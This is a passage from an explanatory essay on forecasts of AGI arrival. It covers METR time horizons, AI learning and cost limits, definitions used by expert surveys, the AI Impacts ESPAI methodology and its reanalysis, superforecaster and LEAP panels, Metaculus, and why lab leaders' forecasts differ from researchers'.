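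Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this difference using internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes.

Those ratios probably overstate the difference. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's own measurements of those models. Task lengths are also measured differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times are new to the project, like a freshly hired contractor. An employee who knows the code could do the same task much faster, so it would count as a shorter task. These problems might explain much of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it,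 especially since Epoch's test pointed the same way.

Training has therefore found expert-level skills in software and mathematics, but it has not yet found everything an ordinary office employee learns.

### How much experience does it take?

The cleanest test would be to train a model on no more experience than a person gets and see what it could do. By an estimate from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as much. Small models can learn a good deal of English grammar from 100 million words, but they don't come close to a 13-year-old's general competence.

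This comparison may be unfair to the models. Children also see, touch and move, and Llama 3 learned far more facts than any child knows. The comparison also depends on whether earlier learning is counted. A trainee bookkeeper may need six months to learn the job, but only after twenty years of learning other things. If a model's initial training is treated like those twenty years, the model can look like the faster learner, since it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

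OpenAI's recent progress does not by itself show that its models now learn from less data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own codebase. It used log-perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. A larger network, more text or better-chosen text could each produce the same fall. To show that models needed less data, OpenAI would have to compare models that learned from the same amount of it.

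Data is an even bigger problem for robots. The internet has plenty of text but no comparable record of how gripping a cup feels. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even on a screen, time horizons for visual tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because of poor perception.

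Robots can do better with training on a specific job than with a general-purpose model alone. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots making espresso for hours at a time after practising that job. Robots can therefore learn some physical skills with enough practice. But nobody has shown a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar workplace and learn any manual job a new employee could, in about the same time.

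### Learning on the job

A language model normally learns by changing its weights during training, and the weights usually stay fixed after release. The model can still use information in its current conversation or in notes it saved earlier, which may be enough to remember a client's account codes. Such information helps less with skills that are hard to write down, such as sensing when an invoice looks wrong.

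Updating a network's weights continuously could let it keep learning, but new learning can overwrite old. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing old examples in with the new ones, though this takes a lot of computation when the old examples include much of the internet.

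A fair test would give an AI system a job for six months without letting engineers retrain it. To pass, the system would have to do the job better in the sixth month than in the first, and still be able to do everything it could at the start. METR's time horizons don't measure this, because METR starts every attempt afresh. In spring 2026, foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* still described continual learning as a possible coming breakthrough. No company has publicly shown a general-purpose model that learns through months of work as a good new employee does.

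Companies may not need a model that learns on the job. If a developer retrains its model every few months on what thousands of copies have encountered, every copy benefits, which no human workforce can match. Retraining would work well for a change in tax law, which affects every client, but much less well for the habits of a single firm, especially if its records are private.

### At what cost?

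Using a model costs more than running it, because someone also has to check the work and pay for failed attempts. If each run costs *c*, checking it costs *r*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, each good result costs (*c* + *r*)/*p* on average.

Suppose a bookkeeper charges $200 for a job, while an AI run costs $5 and succeeds half the time. If checking each run costs $20, each good result costs $50. But if an expert must redo most of the work to check it, at a cost of $150 per run, each good result costs $310 and the bookkeeper is cheaper. These prices are invented, but they illustrate why AI can be cheap for code that a computer can test and poor value for work that needs judgment, even if running the model costs almost nothing.

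The formula also assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success. METR found otherwise with GPT-5, a model from 2025. On tasks of roughly its horizon length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, had mixed results on another third, and always failed on the rest, where retrying doesn't help.

A firm could test the claim about cost by comparing the full cost of using AI, including supervision, with what it would pay people for work of the same quality. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, which is encouraging for software, but there is no such evidence for the full range of human work.

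### What the definitions of AGI require

The best-known forecasts of AGI require different combinations of these abilities. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. For full automation of labour (FAOL), the survey asked only whether the machines "could be built", although Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. The FAOL wording also allows a different machine for each occupation.

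The Forecasting Research Institute specifies that the LEAP panel's definition compares AI with how well professionals performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise if people get better at their jobs by using AI.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets much narrower conditions. According to Manifold's copy of the question, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. It must also score highly on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems, and be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A Manifold user objected, in *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might still qualify.

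None of the four definitions requires AI to learn from as little experience as people do. A company could meet any of them with a model that needed 100,000 times as much text as a child does, if there were enough data for every required skill. Enough data seems more likely to exist for programming than for plumbing.

| Requirement | HLMI | FAOL | LEAP | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine with the skills can exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
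| Developers can produce the skills, by training or otherwise | For every task | For every occupation | For at least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | For four tests |
| Learning from human amounts of experience | No | No | No | No |
| Learning on the job | Only where a task demands it | Only where an occupation demands it | Only where the tasks demand it | No |
| Useful cost | Cheaper than people | Cheaper than people | At most five times the cost of human labour | No limit |
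| Physical skills | Yes | Yes | No | Assembling a model car |
| One system for everything | No | No | Yes | Yes |

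## What do surveys of researchers and forecasters find?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first widely cited polls on AI timelines in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited about 550 people and 170 replied. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, though about one in six respondents said the chance would never reach 90%.

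Invitations went to people from two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Attendees of the AGI conferences gave a median of 2040 for even odds, while the most-cited authors gave 2050, so the choice of whom to invite could move the answer by a decade. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, which makes the comparison rough.

### How ESPAI works

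The researchers' median of 2047 comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, the group tried to invite everyone who had recently published at certain leading venues, rather than hand-picking experts. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The group added three more conferences and a journal in 2023.

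AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that the organisers wrote individually to around 20,000 researchers in 2023, offered payment and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views on AI risk would have less influence on who took part. About 15% of those invited answered at least one question.

The organisers put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that they could cover more topics without making the survey longer. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every *task*, and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns every *occupation*. Because both groups were chosen at random, they should have held similar opinions, so a large difference between their answers must come mostly from the questions.

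AI Impacts also randomly assigned each respondent one of two question formats, which they kept throughout. Half got fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone arriving to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed years and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years.

### From three answers to a curve

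Three answers leave most years blank. To fill them in, Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero, suit waiting times and can have a long tail. The chance that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/θ) *u*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*u*) d*u*

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1.

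Take a respondent who thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Those were the median answers to the three fixed-probability questions in 2023, according to the raw figures that Adamczewski published, so this person is a composite. The fitting program looks for the values of *k* and θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

(*F*(5) − 0.1)² + (*F*(20) − 0.5)² + (*F*(50) − 0.9)²

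The best-fitting values are about *k* = 1.59 and θ = 15.6 years. The curve then gives 9.5% at 5 years, 50.4% at 20 and 89.5% at 50. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass exactly through all three points, but it comes very close.

The curve also supplies answers the respondent never gave, and these can be compared with the answers of people who got the fixed-years questions.

| Years from 2023 | Chance of HLMI on the fitted curve | Median answer to the fixed-years question |
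|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 82% | 50% |

Respondents who were given a probability and asked to name a year made much earlier forecasts for AI than those who were given a number of years and asked to name a probability. Grace and colleagues found this pattern in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the first group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

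One possible reason is that the question's format suggests an answer. Someone asked about the next ten years may take the question as a hint that ten years is a short time, while someone asked to name the date when the chance reaches 10% must accept that it will get that high at some point. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

Finally, the researchers averaged all respondents' probabilities that HLMI would have arrived by each year. The combined curve reaches 50% in 2047, 24 years after the survey. That date lies between the two formats' answers and would have been different with another mix of formats.

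### What each wave found

The dates below are for a 50% chance. The respondent counts are for the whole survey, and only some respondents answered each question.

| Wave | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely moved in the six years to 2022, despite GPT-3 and much other progress. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI changed much less between the last two surveys, from 2029 to 2027.

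The obvious explanation for the sudden change is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The larger pool of respondents is a less likely explanation, since researchers from the four new venues and the original two gave similar answers. Chance is also unlikely, because Grace and colleagues found that the change was statistically significant for both milestones among people who got the fixed-probability format.

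Researchers revised their other forecasts much less. In both years, AI Impacts asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the predicted dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of the dates were already early, which left less room for change, but the expected wait for HLMI shrank by about a third. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' views on particular problems less than their general impression of how close human-level AI was.

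AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" around October 2025, when the 2023 paper appeared in a journal. The 2047 figure therefore reflects researchers' views before reasoning models, and before AI agents could do hours of software work.

### Why the same researchers gave both 2047 and 2116

Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet its forecast date was more than sixty years later in all three waves. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted themselves.

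The gap appears in both question formats. Among researchers who named dates, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who named probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. A typical AI researcher in 2023 therefore put the chance of full automation within 20 years at 50% or 30% when asked about HLMI, and at less than 10% or 2% when asked about FAOL, depending on whether the question asked for dates or probabilities.

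Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts without choosing among them. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who expected a war or a ban on AI research would have had reason to give FAOL a later date.

However, this can't plausibly explain most of the gap. The FAOL curve reaches only 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50%. If HLMI implies FAOL, the chance of FAOL by 2051 must be at least half the chance of no disruption, so a 20% chance of FAOL means the chance of no disruption is at most 40%. Respondents would have had to see at least a 60% chance of major disruption to science by the middle of the century.

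A better explanation may be the questions respondents answered first. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and to estimate when that would happen. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). People who have just thought about a job that is very hard to automate are likely to give a late date for automating all jobs. A question about "every task" is more abstract and brings fewer difficult cases to mind.

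Some respondents may also have misinterpreted the occupation question. After testing the questions on volunteers, AI Impacts thought people might picture physical work when they heard "occupation" but not "task". Respondents might also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, despite being told to consider only what was feasible. Both readings would make FAOL later, so the 2116 forecast may be later than when researchers expect machines to have the necessary abilities.

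Answers to another AI Impacts question favour the earlier date. It asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time remaining would be 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But this estimate is for single areas of research, and machines couldn't do everything until the slowest area reached human level.

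The averages also hide how much respondents disagreed about FAOL. Adamczewski found that one large group thought full automation almost certain by 2080 or 2100, while another thought it almost impossible by then. The combined forecast of 2116 falls between the two groups and is close to what few respondents believed. Answers about HLMI were less polarised.

### Adamczewski's alternative analysis

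AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data and plans to use the code for future surveys. Adamczewski proposed treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and giving them equal weight. With the other changes described below, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

One reason to combine the HLMI and FAOL dates is that when researchers publish two very different numbers, readers can choose the one they like, and in practice most hear only about the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. AI Impacts also already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probability answers, which disagree too, so refusing to merge tasks and occupations is a little inconsistent.

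Still, 2073 may not be a better estimate of what researchers believe. If many of them misread the occupation question as being about adoption, including it in the average adds an error. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement. The safest use of 2073 is to caution against quoting 2047 without mentioning the occupation question.

The other numerical change is using the median of respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean. Suppose three people give a milestone a 1%, 5% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. When the curve is a mean, a few confident optimists can raise its early part, and a few people who think the milestone nearly impossible can hold down its later part. In Adamczewski's reproduction of the original method, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

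The mean also barely reflects the difference between unlikely and extremely unlikely. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%, and if the second says 0.1% instead, it falls only to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 3.2% and 1.0% in these cases. That method fails on this survey because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result. Adamczewski chose the median largely for convenience and had very low confidence that it was better than the mean.

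Adamczewski was much more confident about replacing the gamma curves, which sometimes distort respondents' answers. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The original method measures errors as plain differences in probability, so it treats the gap between 90% and near-certainty as small. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's answers. This hardly changed the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable. Question wording and the averaging method affect the final date far more than the choice of curve.

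### Do the respondents represent AI researchers?

In 2023, 85% of the people invited did not take part, and their missing opinions could matter a great deal. If respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by some year and everyone else would have said 35%, the true average for the profession would be about 37%. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' announcement of the results argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may have been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently.

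AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons show that the organisers did their job well, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

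To check whether the sample was representative, the organisers looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't responded. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part, and researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely. The Asia-educated group expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

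Much of AI Impacts' defence concerns a different result, the median 5% chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. For example, it points out that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. That is good evidence that worried researchers didn't create the 5% figure, but it isn't much evidence about the dates. The invitation concealed the questions about extinction, but the phrase "the future of AI progress" made it clear that the survey was about timelines. Researchers excited about rapid progress may have been more likely to take part, as may those tired of hearing about it. Comparing nationalities and genders wouldn't reveal either effect.

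### Did they think about their answers?

AI Impacts' records contradict another suggestion from critics, that many respondents gave up or skipped the hard questions. Of the people who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Some questions have few answers only because the organisers showed them to few people. The organisers had also tested the wording by asking volunteers to think aloud as they took the survey.

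Respondents may not have thought hard about their answers, though. They spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower progress would have been with half as much computing power, data or funding, unexpectedly many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggested that some had misunderstood the question. A few careless answers barely affect a median, but using medians doesn't help if most respondents gave a question little thought.

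People may also be bad at putting beliefs into numbers. In one experiment, researchers told participants the odds of certain rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts notes that this result has been observed only once, and that someone who meant a tiny risk would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. The problem is probably less serious for timelines, because the important probabilities are between 10% and 90%, where people have more practice.

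### Can AI researchers forecast at all?

AI Impacts mostly accepts the objection that its respondents aren't forecasters. It calls their answers rough estimates and says that individual predictions differ so widely that most must be quite inaccurate. Respondents didn't seem fully aware of how much they differed. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% thought "not much" and only 10% thought a lot.

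AI Impacts defends its surveys by arguing that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides not to prepare for advanced AI is implicitly betting that it will arrive late, and the pooled guesses of informed people are often better than an official's unstated one. AI Impacts would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model if one existed. But Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which the median dates from quantitative models ranged from 2052 to after 3000, so formal models had not brought forecasters closer to agreement.

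This is a reasonable defence of asking researchers, but it doesn't justify treating their median as precise, because question wording alone produced differences much larger than the gap between 2047 and, say, 2055. A planner can safely conclude that in 2023 the profession considered human-level AI possible within a decade and likely within a century.

### Superforecasters and the 2022 tournament

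If the problem is a lack of forecasting skill, one remedy is to ask people who have forecast well before. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did this between June and October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as accuracy, because many questions wouldn't have answers for decades.

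For AGI, forecasters predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. This avoided the need for a technical test, but it made the forecast depend partly on Bostrom's judgment and on his being alive to give it. The median superforecaster put the chance at about 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. These figures imply that the chance would reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2100, later than the HLMI date that AI researchers gave in 2023.

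Superforecasters were not necessarily right to be more cautious. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did on questions about the 18 months to October 2026.

### LEAP

Unlike AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people in each wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so it can tell whether they have changed their minds. It chooses LEAP's experts, who include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, for their standing, so they represent the field less well than everyone who published at a conference.

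Its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI, defined as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. But a footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a stricter standard, in which the system must beat the top human performance on most non-physical work.

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047. Both groups gave the assumption an 80% chance of being true. Multiplying by that 80%, as before, puts the experts' overall chance at about 20% by 2039 and the superforecasters' at about 40% by 2047.

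That is a large change from the XPT, in which superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at 21%. The comparison is loose because the two groups contained different people and answered different questions, but people LEAP surveyed twice also shifted in the same direction. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

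The panel's other answers help explain the late AGI date. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups therefore expected about two more decades to pass before AI could do nearly all office work. Someone who thinks programming ability will soon transfer to other jobs, or speed up AI research, should expect a much shorter gap.

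LEAP also has a wording problem. For many questions about the distant future, it asks experts to predict what the panel will believe, because nobody can write an exact test for the outcome. In an early wave, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. This is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance, because an expert could be certain that the scenario would not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it had. After a reader writing as titotal criticised how the result was presented, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

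The AGI question is better because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the answer still depends on both when the technology arrives and when the panel agrees that it has. Someone might expect the technology in 2035 but think the panel will argue about it until 2040.

### Metaculus

Metaculus updates its forecast whenever a user submits a new prediction, whereas surveys can be years apart. In 2023 its median date for AGI was 2039, according to Grace and colleagues, and by 2025 it had moved up to 2031. 80,000 Hours reported that the February 2026 forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, about two years later than the 2025 median. Sarma and colleagues also found that prediction markets in early 2026 centred on the 2030s.

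These dates are much earlier than LEAP's from the same spring, partly because the milestones differ. A system can meet Metaculus's four conditions without outperforming professionals across every office job. The participants also differ. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to follow a question about it for years. Nobody knows who decided not to forecast on Metaculus, whereas AI Impacts can count the researchers who didn't respond to its invitation.

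## How large is the gap on a matched question, and what explains it?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within one to three years at about 50%. A few months later the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave 2050 as their median date for AGI. The two forecasts describe different systems, and LEAP's depends on a condition that Amodei's doesn't have, so the apparent gap of more than twenty years is not a fair comparison. A fair comparison would use the probability each gives for the same system arriving by the same year.

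### LEAP's forecast without its condition

The condition is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, so multiplying the conditional probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional one.

| Year | Chance of AGI if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the date at which it passes 50% is

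2050 + 15 × (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 2057.5

The experts' unconditional median is therefore about 2057, seven years later than the date most people would quote.

The calculation is approximate because the Forecasting Research Institute reported the median answer to each question, and the product of two medians is not usually the median of the products. Suppose three experts think there is a 50%, 80% and 95% chance that the panel will agree by 2100. If it does, they think there is a 60%, 10% and 25% chance, respectively, that AGI will arrive by 2039. Multiplying the medians (80% and 25%) gives 20%, but the experts' overall chances are 30%, 8% and 24%, which have a median of 24%.

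The straight line adds another small error, because forecasters usually assign less probability to each later year, which would put the 50% point slightly before 2057. Neither problem matters much when the date being compared is in the 2020s.

### What "two to three years" means on the same scale

Suppose a lab leader said in spring 2026 that AGI, as LEAP defines it, was "two to three years" away, and take the middle of that range, the end of 2028. The phrase doesn't include a probability, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what probability the leader had in mind.

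| What the leader meant | Leader's chance by the end of 2028 | When LEAP's experts reach the same chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain by then | 90% | Not before 2100 | No figure |
| As likely as not by then | 50% | About 2057 | 29 years |
| A one-in-four chance by then | 25% | About 2042 | 14 years |
| 2028 is the single most likely year | 19% | About 2038 | 10 years |

The 19% comes from the invented forecast used earlier to show how a most likely year differs from a median. "Almost certain" has no matching date because the probability LEAP's experts give never exceeds 80% this century.

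The gap can also be measured in probability. If LEAP's curve rises evenly from zero at the time of the survey to 20% in 2039, it implies about a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. A leader who puts the chance by then at 50% has an estimate about twelve times as high.

Amodei's forecast leaves less room for interpretation because he gave two probabilities. He put the chance of his milestone within ten years, by early 2036, at about 90%, while LEAP's curve reaches about 15% by then. The two sides therefore disagree regardless of how one reads the word "possibly".

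Company leaders and researchers disagree less about the earliest plausible dates. 80,000 Hours estimated the year by which each group would have given AGI a 25% chance of arriving. Its estimates were 2026 for company leaders, as of January 2025, and about 2032 for the researchers surveyed in 2023. That gap of about six years compares with almost twenty for a 50% chance, which one leader put at 2028 and the researchers at 2047. The 2026 figure is rough because 80,000 Hours inferred it from statements that mostly included no probabilities.

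### How much comes from definitions

Changing the definition can move a forecast by more than the whole gap. In 2023, the researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2116. Their dates for a 10% chance were much closer together. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as 2027 and 2037.

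A leader who expects AGI by the end of 2028 gives a date 19 years earlier than the researchers' answer to one question and 88 years earlier than their answer to the other. According to *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, originally meant "task" to include whole occupations.

Confusion over such definitions is much older than today's AI companies. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". This sounds like a forecast of full automation, but Simon expected people to go on working. Muehlhauser, who reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, checked the original text and found that Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

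Definitions explain less of the gap between the imagined leader and LEAP. A model that first ran inside a company in 2028 might need a few years to go on sale, become cheap enough and convince most of the panel. Even if that took five years, the leader's date would move only to 2033, and 24 of the 29 years would remain unexplained.

In Amodei's case, matching the definitions would widen the gap. A system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields should be harder to build than one that beats 90th-percentile professionals, yet he expects the harder system much sooner.

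LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, later than the researchers' median of 2047 for HLMI. This is puzzling because LEAP's definition excludes physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach than HLMI, and its experts answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The choice of respondents and the requirement that the panel agree must also be affecting the dates.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

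In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and a large sample of US adults mostly the same questions. One question was when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from writing everyday e-mails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. It was only about AI's ability, whether or not anyone would use AI for these tasks. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

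The wording and the deadline were the same for both groups, although respondents may have imagined different discoveries. A large gap between insiders and outsiders therefore remains even without the most obvious differences in definition.

However, these percentages are shares of people and don't measure how confident anyone was. Someone who thinks a discovery by 2030 is 55% likely and someone who is certain of it would probably both say yes. If every employee put the chance at 55% and every member of the public put it at 45%, 100% of employees and 0% of the public could say yes. The difference in confidence may be much smaller than 52 percentage points.

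The two samples also differ, as Park (2026) details in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. It asked half of them about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic ran the staff poll itself. It received 1,334 answers from all departments and didn't weight them, so the 91% describes the employees who chose to respond.

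Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and Anthropic left them out of its percentages. Counting them as people who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery would reduce the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the original 39% rose to 44%. Public opinion on this question is either changing quickly or hard to measure to within five points.

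The gap was just as wide when people considered their own jobs. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to handle 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

Both groups nevertheless seemed to reason similarly about the economy. In each group, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the groups differ mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do.

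None of this evidence directly measures the gap between lab leaders and AI researchers. Most US adults know little about AI, most Anthropic employees are not leaders, and a system could make a great discovery in mathematics without being able to run an office.

### Interviews inside and outside the labs

A better comparison would compare people with similar training. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were at universities. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

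The interviews were about whether AI could take over AI research, and what would happen if it did. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to this through gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. All seven company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, while one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about it.

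Some individuals didn't fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and a researcher at a leading company expected change to be gradual and rejected the idea that self-improvement would suddenly begin.

The sample is too small to show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts or recommendations. They also sought out people who disagreed with one another. A single author developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study, sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are more useful for finding possible explanations of the gap than for measuring it.

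### Do leaders know something that outsiders don't?

Lab leaders use new models before the public does. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, so its leaders knew roughly what GPT-4 could do by the autumn of 2022. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 led the surveyed researchers to move their HLMI date 13 years earlier, an insider could have made the same change months before them.

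Access to an unreleased model gives insiders an advantage only until its release. If this were the main reason for the gap, outsiders' forecasts would largely catch up with insiders' after every release. LEAP's experts had seen several generations of models by spring 2026 but still expected AGI to take decades.

Anthropic's polls also count against this explanation. Employees and the public gave similar ratings of AI's current abilities but disagreed about the future. If employees predicted early dates because they had seen more powerful models, they should have rated current abilities well above the public's rating. They may have been thinking only of released models when they answered, though, so this evidence isn't decisive.

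Insiders may have learned more from watching AI improve than from any one model. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people in the labs remember both what AI could do two and four years earlier and the arguments made at each stage that progress would stop.

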